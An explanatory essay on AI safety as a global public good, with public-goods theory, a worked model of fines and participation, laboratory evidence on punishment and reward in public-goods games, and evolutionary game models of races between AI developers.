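# Rewards and Penalties for Contributing to AI Safety in a World Without Central Authority

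## Why AI safety is underprovided and what an incentive system must do

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. It includes research on how to control powerful systems, tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards, and disclosure of failures. It also includes restraint, which means delaying a risky system or not building it. Each of these is a *safety contribution*, an action that lowers the risk from AI for others but requires some sacrifice from the company or state that takes it.

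Whoever does AI safety work bears the cost, but much of the benefit goes to others. A company that spends six more months testing a model loses six months of sales, and the testing makes people who never bought its products safer. Within one country, a government can correct this mismatch with taxes, regulation and fines. No government has these powers worldwide, and the companies that build the most capable AI are in several countries. A system that rewards safety contributions across borders, or penalises their absence, therefore has to influence parties that are free to refuse it.

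Economists analyse this kind of problem with the theory of public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI, drawing on experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The report comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### Four kinds of goods

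A good is *rivalrous* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if someone can keep others from using it. A *public good* is neither. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's enjoyment of a meteor shower takes nothing from anyone else's, and nobody can keep others from watching. A public good whose benefits reach everyone in the world, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, is a *global public good*. The other combinations of rivalry and excludability give private, club and common goods, and AI safety includes goods of all four types.

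| Kind of good | Rivalrous | Excludable | Familiar example | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | Oil reserve | Computing power, researchers' time |
| Club | No | Yes | Satellite network | In-house testing tools; incident reports for members only |
| Common | Yes | No | Ocean fish | Public trust in AI companies |
| Public | No | No | Stable climate | Published research, open testing tools, public incident reports, restraint |

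Restraint is the purest public good in the table, because a developer that declines to build a dangerous system cannot reserve the resulting safety for its own customers. Testing tools and incident reports are public goods only if their owners publish them. Barrett makes the same point about fisheries, which are open to all only until someone enforces a licence system. Publishing tools and reports spreads their benefit furthest, but restricting them to members gives outsiders a reason to join. Incident reports are also harder to encourage, because the company that files one faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors benefit from what it learned.

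Public trust is a shared resource that any developer can deplete. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, yet each has a strong incentive to cut corners because most of the damage falls on its competitors.

### Why the supply falls short

*Free riding* means benefiting from the safety that others provide while contributing less than one's share. It would matter less if companies had enough reasons of their own to be careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examined the pressures from customers, courts and regulators in other industries and judged all of them weaker for AI. Customers cannot assess the safety of a complex model, and often its developer cannot either. Many of the people a failure would hurt are not customers. The damage from a catastrophe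 could exceed everything a company owns, which gives the company reason to discount the worst cases. Regulators lack technical knowledge, and companies can relocate. Drug companies also gain from being early to market, but they do not keep cutting safety to get there first. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that law and markets already make drug companies bear more of the losses from failure. Their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, which they concede may not exist.

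Governments face a version of the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Preparation for emergencies suffers too. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect joint crisis response, because everyone benefits from readiness but the burden falls on those who slow down or pay for standby capacity.

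Nobody knows how large the shortfall is, because no one has measured the right benchmark, which is the amount of safety that would leave the world best off. Some kinds of contribution are clearly growing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting the last of the 2026 conferences, which had yet to be held. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers it could retrieve for 2026 had a link to a specialist safety organisation or funder on its list.

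Commitments to restraint, by contrast, have weakened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an outside panel grades AI companies, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. This contrast fits the theory fairly well. Publishing a paper helps others and also earns its authors a reputation, whereas a company that pauses alone bears all the losses and gets a small share of the benefit. The contrast does not prove that free riding was the companies' motive.

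### How contributions add up

Public goods also differ in how individual efforts combine, and Barrett distinguishes three patterns that call for different incentives.

In *aggregate effort* problems, the outcome depends on the total of everyone's contributions. The standard example is cutting greenhouse gas emissions. For AI, Blomquist and colleagues give the example of jointly developing safety assessment standards, since standards that bind only some developers encourage the rest to move to places with lighter rules. Each party gains little from its own contribution, and Barrett adds that one country's effort may lead others to do less. Incentives for this kind of problem have to reach many parties and stay in force for years. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* sets three tests for a climate treaty: it must attract wide participation, secure compliance, and demand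 enough to matter. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 failed these tests. The United States stayed out, and Canada, which joined, exceeded its limit by more than 30%.

A *weakest-link* good depends on whoever does least. A disease, for example, is not eradicated while it survives in one country. Blomquist and colleagues class basic safety capabilities and monitoring in AI as weakest-link goods, because unsafe development in any jurisdiction can endanger people in all of them. Smallpox eradication shows why some contributors need help. By Barrett's figures, it cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, spent over roughly ten years, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Every country gained, yet the effort nearly failed, partly because some poor countries lacked the means to do their share. When those doing least are willing but unable to do more, money and technical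 help can achieve more than fines. A developer that profits from lax safety needs a penalty as well.

A *single best shot* needs only one success. An American charity funded the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. The AI counterpart would be a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. According to Barrett, the party that gains most will probably pay alone if its gain exceeds the whole cost. If only the combined gains exceed the cost, the parties have to pool their money, as European states did for the physics laboratory CERN. Supplying such a good mostly requires concentrated funding and a way to share the result, and enforcement matters little. But a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* observes that these goods are undersupplied without coordination because leaders would rather have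 another country pay. Whoever pays also chooses the problem. Barrett cites an estimate that only 10% of the world's health research money in 2000 went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the poorest people. Safety research financed by one AI company may likewise suit that company's systems best.

Restraint fits none of these patterns neatly. Barrett's book gives it its own category, *mutual restraint*, with nuclear non-proliferation as an example, and AI Impacts (2016) applied that category to governments that might race to build superintelligent AI. Restraint requires no shared budget, but it requires enforcement and can be as fragile as a weakest-link good. For example, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which the danger depends on the most capable system anyone has built, so a single unrestrained firm can undo the benefit of its rival's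 caution.

### The actors and their leverage

*Frontier developers*, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time, are few. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that industry produces over 90% of notable models and that the frontier is increasingly concentrated in a few organisations. Their main input is *compute*, the processing power used to train and run models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and Anthropic probably held over a million. The small number of developers ought to help, since Barrett finds that smaller groups supply public goods more easily.

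These developers differ widely in what they already contribute. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, Anthropic led with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades deserve some caution, partly because the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral ignored the institute's survey. They are the bottom four, so part of the gap may be due to their not responding.

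Once a developer releases an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run, nobody can recall the copies or monitor how people use them. A penalty has to take effect before release, because even a developer that regrets releasing a model can do little about it afterwards.

Chip makers don't build frontier models, but they can decide who gets the chips needed to build them. Stanford HAI reports that almost all AI computing power comes through a single foundry in Taiwan. This gives whoever controls access to the chips unusually strong influence over AI development, but chip makers profit from selling more of them.

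The United States and China can coerce the developers on their own territory, and each might gain enough from safety to enforce some of it whatever the other does. But the two are strategic rivals, and each has reason to fear that restraint at home will give the other a lead. States that only use AI share the danger and have no frontier developer to restrain, but they can set conditions for selling into their markets. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's summary of this mismatch, that those best able to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa.

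### Two conditions for any scheme

Unlike a national law, an international scheme needs actors to choose to join it as well as obey it. The *compliance condition* is that a member does better by keeping the rules than by breaking them. The *participation condition* is that an actor does better inside the scheme than outside it. These conditions can conflict, as a small example shows.

Suppose ten developers each decide whether to spend 10 on safety, and each contribution is worth 4 to every developer, including the one who makes it. If all ten contribute, each receives 40 and spends 10, for a net gain of 30. But a developer that stops contributing saves 10 and loses only 4, so it is better off by 6 whatever the others do. If all ten free ride for this reason, each gains nothing.

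Now let them set up a scheme with inspections and a fine *F*. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*. With probability *q* they make a *false positive*, a finding of violation against a member that in fact complied. When everyone else complies, an honest member expects 30 − *qF* and a cheat expects 36 − *pF*. Honesty pays when

(*p* − *q*)*F* > 6.

With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, the fine must exceed 30. If inspectors were as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty, no fine would deter cheating.

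At a fine of 30, a compliant member expects 27. A lone outsider gets 36, because it collects 4 from each of the nine members, pays nothing and risks no fine. It would therefore need a further inducement of 9 to join. Doubling the fine makes cheating much less attractive, but it also raises the expected cost of a wrongful fine, which widens the gap to 12.

| *p* | *q* | Fine | Honest member | Secret cheat | Lone outsider | Inducement needed |
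|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 | 27 | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 60 | 24 | 18 | 36 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 12 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 36 | 6 |

Every fine in the table except 60 is the break-even fine, and a slightly higher one would make honesty the better choice for a member. At the break-even fine, the inducement equals 6*p*/(*p* − *q*), so it depends only on how often inspectors punish the innocent relative to the guilty. Better *verification*, meaning checks that the other parties trust, lowers both the fine and the inducement. Even flawless inspection leaves a gap of 6, because only members can be fined. A benefit reserved for members could close this gap, as could a cost imposed on outsiders, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. A subsidy for safety would also help, since cutting the cost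 of contributing from 10 to 7 would halve both the required fine and the inducement.

With a fine of 30 and no inducement to join, the scheme settles at four members, and the other six developers benefit without joining. This assumes that members abandon the scheme if it leaves them worse off than having none. Each member of a scheme with *k* members has an expected payoff of 4*k* − 13, so three members would lose 1 each, while four would gain 3 each. No one leaves a group of four, because the remaining three would then abandon the scheme. A member that leaves a group of five raises its payoff from 7 to 16, because the other four keep the scheme going.

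Barrett describes the same problem in real treaties. A threat must be severe enough to deter and also credible, meaning that the punishers are better off carrying it out than not. When many countries supply a good together, they mostly hurt themselves if they withdraw their contributions to punish one defector. For example, other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States declined to join.

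The example assumes ten identical developers, but real developers differ. Barrett thinks differences can make provision easier, as long as those who gain most compensate the rest. The example also leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, either of which could support cooperation without fines.

### Objections to treating safety as a public good

One worry is that if safety is everybody's job, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid blame. In response, Blomquist and colleagues recommend building on national and regional rules first, as nuclear and aviation safety did, with clear lines of accountability at each level. This seems adequate, since the theory doesn't require equal shares of responsibility. They also worry that companies will invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away, but they offer only a general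 call for incentives that preserve private investment.

The complaint of poorer states is harder to answer. They did little to create the danger, and uniform safety rules could slow their access to a technology they need for development. Critics of climate governance have argued that apparently neutral frameworks let powerful countries set terms for everyone else. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", and Blomquist and colleagues similarly propose giving poorer states technical help and a real voice in AI governance. This approach also makes sense apart from fairness. A state that values each contribution at 1 instead of 4, and must still give up 10 to contribute, gains nothing even when all ten states contribute, so it has no reason to join on equal terms.

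Another objection is that some safety work also makes AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They regard shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response protocols as separable from capability work, and alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend, as closely tied to it. States may refuse to share safety work with rivals when it is tied to capabilities. The proposed remedy is disclosure through trusted intermediaries, who would pass on safety methods and withhold sensitive details. That might work for a testing protocol, but it is harder to see how it would work for a training method whose safety benefit and commercial value come from the same technique.

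The boundary is also uncertain in areas that could attract a lot of money. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is one example. Blomquist and colleagues first cite it as work that could enable riskier applications, and later as work that developers can credibly separate from capability gains. It was the largest safety category in the conference study, with 657 of 2,328 papers. A fund that rewarded safety research would have to decide early on whether interpretability qualifies.

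Where the boundary is vague, companies can also relabel capability work as safety, a practice known as *safety-washing*. The available measures would detect little of it. The conference study classified papers from titles and abstracts, and it describes the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields as inherently fuzzy. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title alone. It found Anthropic's safety share falling and OpenAI's rising, but it counted a blog post and a research paper as equal units. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at staffing instead and guessed that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A company could improve its score on any of these measures by changing paper titles or job titles.

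Blomquist and colleagues leave the search for reliable metrics to future research. Until someone finds them, it is safer to reward acts that an outsider can check, such as building a shutdown mechanism that works when tested or filing an incident report on time. Under this approach, open-ended research is the hardest contribution to reward, even though a best-shot breakthrough would have to come from it.

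## Public-goods experiments: when punishment raises contributions

The ten-developer example assumed that somebody would inspect the members and fine the cheats. Since the 1990s economists have tested whether people will do this voluntarily, mostly with a laboratory task called the *public goods game*. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, regardless of who paid in. Players therefore face the same temptation to free ride as the ten developers.

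### Punishment by fellow players

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; journal version 2000), Fehr and Gächter placed 112 students in groups of four and had them play ten periods with punishment and ten without. Each player had 20 tokens per period to keep or put in a shared pot, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens and raised the group's total by 0.6.

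In the punishment periods, players saw what each member had given and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. One punishment point cost 1 token and took 10% of the target's income for that period, and ten points cost 30 tokens and took all of it. A player who cares only about money would never pay for this, so in theory the option should have made no difference.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
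|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each period, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each period, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the group average, and punished them harder the further they fell short. In the fixed groups, players who had held something back and were punished for it gave more in the next period 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average. Players also punished in the last period, when they could gain nothing from it, and in sessions where no two people ever met twice. Fehr and Gächter think the motive is anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had put in 2 francs while the rest put in 14 to 18, and the median anger was 6 on a seven-point scale. Their 2002 *Nature* article, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, reached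 the same conclusion about emotion and again found that cooperation broke down when punishment was impossible.

Without punishment, contributions can decline even when few players are committed free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to people who are willing to match others but prefer to give slightly less. A player who resents free riding and has no way to punish it can only stop giving, which hurts everybody. Irwin (2008), in the World Bank background paper *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, concluded that cooperators should be able to punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation.

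Punishment has its own free-rider problem. Suppose a sanction makes its target give 4.6 tokens more in the next period. Each of the other three members gains 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84 tokens. The member who spent 2 tokens on the sanction therefore loses 0.16 tokens unless the improvement lasts, while the other two gain 1.84 without spending anything. Economists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*, because enforcing contributions is itself a contribution that everyone would rather leave to others. Anger was enough to overcome this problem in the laboratory, but it seems a much weaker force in a trade ministry that would have to sanction one of its country's largest trading partners.

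In the first period, groups also earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. With punishment, the fixed groups were ahead by the fourth period and finished about 20% ahead, but the reshuffled groups took nine periods to get ahead.

### Choosing a group that punishes

In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose whether to play under a punishment rule, a choice these students did not have. Their experiment is therefore the closest laboratory test of the participation condition. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment and repeat it exactly in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

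The original had 84 participants in seven groups of 12, who played for 30 rounds. At the start of every round, each player joined either a community with sanctions or one without. Players then divided 20 tokens between themselves and their community's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared among its members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the community with sanctions could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. A player could earn 52 tokens a round in a fully cooperative community, compared with 40 in one where nobody contributed.

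In the first round, 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than those in the group without them. By the last round, 93% were in the group with sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum, while the few in the other group earned 41.9.

Lo Iacono and colleagues ran the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The result met all their criteria in Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions by the end, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning community's higher earnings were not statistically significant. More than half the players in every laboratory chose sanctions at once, so the initial reluctance to choose them did not recur. The team cancelled sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi because of the pandemic, so the replication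 shows little about places outside Europe.

This is good evidence that people will accept sanctions once they see that sanctions leave them better off. But the design makes joining much more attractive than it would be for AI safety. Each community divided its pot only among its members, so a player who stayed outside got nothing from their contributions. In the terms of the previous section, the players were producing a club good. By contrast, a developer that stays out of a safety agreement still benefits from the lower risk. Henrich (2006) pointed out in a *Science* commentary on the original study that people copy those who do well, which helps cooperative arrangements spread. If outsiders do better than members, as the lone outsider did in the ten-developer example, copying would work against the agreement.

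### Punishment of contributors

Fehr and Gächter noticed that players occasionally punished people who gave more than average. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that this was common in some places. They ran the four-player game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, using the same 20 tokens and 0.4 return, for ten periods with punishment and ten without. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

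Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. With punishment, they ranged from 5.7 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. Boston's average almost doubled from 9.3, while Athens's fell from 6.4. Punishment did not significantly change contributions in five of the 16 cities.

The cities differed mainly in *antisocial punishment*, in which a player punishes someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. In some cities, players punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge partly explains antisocial punishment. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one period tended to punish contributors in the next, presumably because contributors were the most likely to have punished them. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries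 with a weak rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, but this link is only suggestive because there were only one or two student samples per country.

The players did not know who had punished them, whereas a state that loses access to chips or markets knows which country is responsible and can retaliate against that country's companies, whether or not they behaved well. Herrmann and colleagues offer the damage from antisocial punishment as one reason modern societies leave punishment to the state, but no central authority exists to take over punishment between states.

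### Whether punishment is worth its cost

Higher contributions do not necessarily make people better off. Most early studies also varied only one or two features of the game at a time. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 at once, including group size (2 to 20), number of rounds (1 to 30), the price of punishing and whether players could chat. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 combinations, comparing games with and without punishment.

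Punishment raised contributions from 73% of the endowment to 80%. But average earnings, after deducting the costs of punishing and being punished, fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means universal free riding and 1 means full cooperation. In a second wave, which tested 20 new settings several times each, they fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference just short of statistical significance. The effect varied widely between settings. In one setting of that wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81, and in another it cut them from 0.72 to 0.40.

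Whether players could communicate mattered more than three times as much as any other feature in predicting whether punishment was worthwhile. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only when players could talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to punish. The cost to the punisher and the loss to the punished player hardly mattered, though the researchers allow that their statistical model may have missed an effect. They also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results. None was more accurate than the model, and the academics did no better than the laypeople. Anyone designing an international penalty should therefore be wary of relying on intuition about whether it will bring a net benefit.

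*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but did not sway genuine free riders.

Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment worked better when players could also reward one another. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Daniel Balliet and colleagues found that rewards and punishments raised cooperation by statistically similar amounts, but the two differ in cost. Under Gürerk and colleagues' rules, a one-token reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a one-token punishment destroys that token and three of the target's. But a threat that everyone believes requires no spending, whereas rewards must be paid every time someone contributes. Rewards therefore suit contributions that few parties make, such as a research breakthrough, and penalties suit rules that nearly everyone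 will keep.

### Paying someone to monitor and punish

A group can also deal with the second-order problem by funding an enforcer in advance, as taxpayers fund a police force. In a 2012 experiment by Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, players could pay into a fund that would punish free riders, or wait and punish them individually. The fund cost money even when nobody misbehaved, but most players still chose it when it also punished people who gave to the common pot but not to the fund. A treaty inspectorate would similarly need to prevent members from quietly ceasing to pay their dues.

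Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations, and looked for what the long-lasting arrangements had in common. One feature was monitoring by the users themselves or by people who answered to them. Another was *graduated sanctions*, meaning penalties that start small and rise when offences are more serious or repeated.

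Many of these communities made monitoring easy or even profitable. Where farmers took turns with irrigation water, the farmer next in line had a strong reason to watch the one before. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half the fine. Ostrom argued that a mild first penalty keeps someone who broke a rule in a bad year inside the scheme and shows everybody else that people who break the rules get caught.

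Graduated sanctions also limit the harm from false positives. In the ten-developer example, inspectors catch a cheat 30% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest member 10% of the time, so a single inspection is three times as likely to find a violation by a cheat as by an honest member. If errors are independent, two inspections will both find a violation 9% of the time for a persistent cheat and 1% of the time for an honest member, a ratio of nine to one. Reserving the heavy fine for a second finding therefore spares most innocent members. The drawback is that the heavy fine comes later, which is acceptable for overgrazing but not for a violation that could do irreversible harm the first time.

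Ostrom's communities were mostly small and stable, and their members expected to be neighbours for life. Her laboratory work with James Walker and Roy Gardner, published in 1992, kept some of those features. As Fehr and Gächter describe it, the players stayed in one group for an unknown number of periods, could build reputations, and in some sessions talked face to face. The leading AI developers are also few and deal with each other repeatedly, so they may be closer to this setting than to a group of strangers.

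### Shared disasters and unknown thresholds

The risk of a shared loss can motivate people to contribute even without a punisher. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave six players €40 each and asked them to contribute a total of €120 over ten rounds, with each player giving €0, €2 or €4 per round. If a group missed the target, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the session, of losing whatever money they had left. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* sets out these rules and repeats the game.

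If the players split the burden equally, each kept €20 for certain. If nobody gave anything, each could expect €4 at the highest risk (90%), €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest, so paying made clear sense only at the highest risk. Even then, only about half the groups succeeded.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players negotiate and varied what they knew. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1.00, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

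With a known threshold, 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 did. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Of the 20 groups that faced this uncertainty, 16 were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. The 20 groups had proposed higher targets than the groups with a known threshold but bought about half as many chips.

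The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, the remaining player's last few chips determine whether each player loses €15. If the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 that each player gets for every chip bought. No selfish player would spend €1.00 to gain €0.20, although the chip is worth €2.00 to the ten players together.

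By the same calculation, an uncertainty range of *w* chips is narrow enough for an expensive chip to pay for itself if 15/*w* + 0.05 > 1, which requires *w* to be below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested several ranges with the same payoffs. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports the results.

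| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1.00 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through the game would help groups that started out very unsure of the threshold. Six players had $40 each, and the threshold lay somewhere between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some groups learned that it was between $108 and $132. Of these groups, 70% gave at least $120, the average threshold, compared with 30% of the groups that had no warning. With ten groups in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of the warned groups reached $132, the amount certain to meet the threshold, although this required an average of just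 $22 per player. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, had little effect.

This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to become catastrophic, and the uncertainty is surely wider than a few per cent. The finding also suggests one reason promises to pause at red lines might not last. When Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, but when they didn't, more than three quarters gave less. Even so, an uncertain threshold seems better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that groups give more when they fear a threshold they cannot locate than when they face only gradual harm. Barrett and Dannenberg advise changing the payoffs instead of relying on fear, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out.

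### Differences between players and developers

All these players faced small stakes. Fehr and Gächter's student participants earned about $34 each, and punishment could take no more than one period's earnings. A frontier developer might gain billions from breaking a rule, so a penalty that is large by ordinary standards could be trivial by comparison. The players were also individuals spending their own money, whereas a company's managers answer to investors and a government's negotiators answer to voters.

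In most of the games, all players had the same endowment and the same power to punish. Inequality makes it harder to agree on who should pay. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a study of rich and poor players in a game like Milinski's, found that the poor contributed disproportionately. In an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, three poor players had to give the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. When the players could then choose freely, the rich still gave much less. But when players could make pledges, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and many more groups succeeded. Unequal power to punish may be harder to fix. Fehr and Gächter's players could all punish one another on the same terms, but few countries could seriously harm the United States or China.

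The players also saw exactly how many tokens everyone had given. AI developers, however, can conceal what they spend on safety, and outsiders may disagree about whether a given project counts. The resulting errors would lead well-meaning members to punish contributors by mistake, with much the same effect as the deliberate antisocial punishment in Athens or Muscat.

Finally, free riding in these games saves a player's own contribution but takes nothing from the other players. A developer that skips safety testing may also reach the market first and take its rivals' customers, so a penalty has to outweigh both the money it saves and the business it gains. Researchers have studied this problem with games built as races.

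## Games and experiments on AI development races

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies races to develop AI using evolutionary game theory, which predicts which strategies spread when players copy whoever does well. Two experiments from 2026 and a 2023 study of private regulators build on the same kind of model.

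### How the race works

Two companies compete over many rounds. In each round, a company makes either a safe move, which costs it something and takes it one step forward, or an unsafe move, which costs nothing and takes it *s* steps forward, where *s* > 1. Both also earn a little each round from their existing products, and the faster company earns more. The first to complete *W* steps wins a large prize *B*, and companies that finish together share it. A company that always makes unsafe moves has a probability *d* of suffering a disaster, which destroys everything it has gained but leaves its rival unharmed.

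When the prize is much larger than the round-by-round earnings, a company's average payoff per round is roughly as follows.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | *B*/2*W* | 0 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − *d*)*sB*/*W* | (1 − *d*)*sB*/2*W* |

The factor *s* appears because an unsafe company reaches the prize in fewer rounds. The companies do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe if *d* > 1 − 1/*s*.

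Companies in the model choose strategies by imitation rather than by reasoning. Each compares its payoff with another company's, and the higher the other's payoff is relative to its own, the more likely it is to copy that company's strategy. When both strategies are equally common, safe play spreads only if its row of the table has the larger sum, which requires *d* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe moves are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger alone is enough to make companies act safely. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if they all acted safely, but imitation leads them to cut corners. Tit for tat, in which a company starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, sustains cooperation in many repeated games. Adding companies that use it doesn't help here, because by the time they respond to an unsafe move, they have already fallen behind.

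Below 33%, Han and colleagues regard unsafe development as beneficial and count suppressing it as over-regulation. However, they measure benefit only by the companies' payoffs. Counting harm to people outside the race would lower the threshold.

### When penalties and rewards help

Han and colleagues then added companies that always play safe and punish a rival that has just made an unsafe move. Punishing slows the rival down, but it also slows the punisher somewhat. In practice, a company might punish a rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it.

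Punishment can work even when it slows both companies equally. If it stops both, nobody wins the prize, and punishers outcompete unsafe companies at every risk level from 33% to 78%. Weaker punishment works only near the top of that range. In a race of 100 steps, slowing both companies by half a step per round lets punishers outcompete unsafe companies once the risk exceeds about 72%, and slowing both by a full step lowers this threshold to about 60%.

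The second-order free-rider problem also arises here. Once punishers have driven out unsafe companies, safe companies that never punish do equally well and can replace the punishers. Unsafe companies can then spread again, so the population cycles.

When the risk of disaster is low, punishment still spreads if it hurts the punished company a lot and the punisher only a little. It then suppresses fast development that would have left the companies better off.

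A company can instead reward a safe partner by giving up some of its own speed to make the partner faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Companies that accept rewards without giving any always do better than those that give them, so rewarders stay rare. They still help safety to spread, provided that a reward speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. For example, if a reward slows the giver by 1.5 steps and speeds up the recipient by 3, rewarders beat unsafe companies once the risk exceeds 44%. Punishment reduced unsafe play at least as much as rewards did, except where rewards were both large and very efficient. But rewards did no damage when the risk was low.

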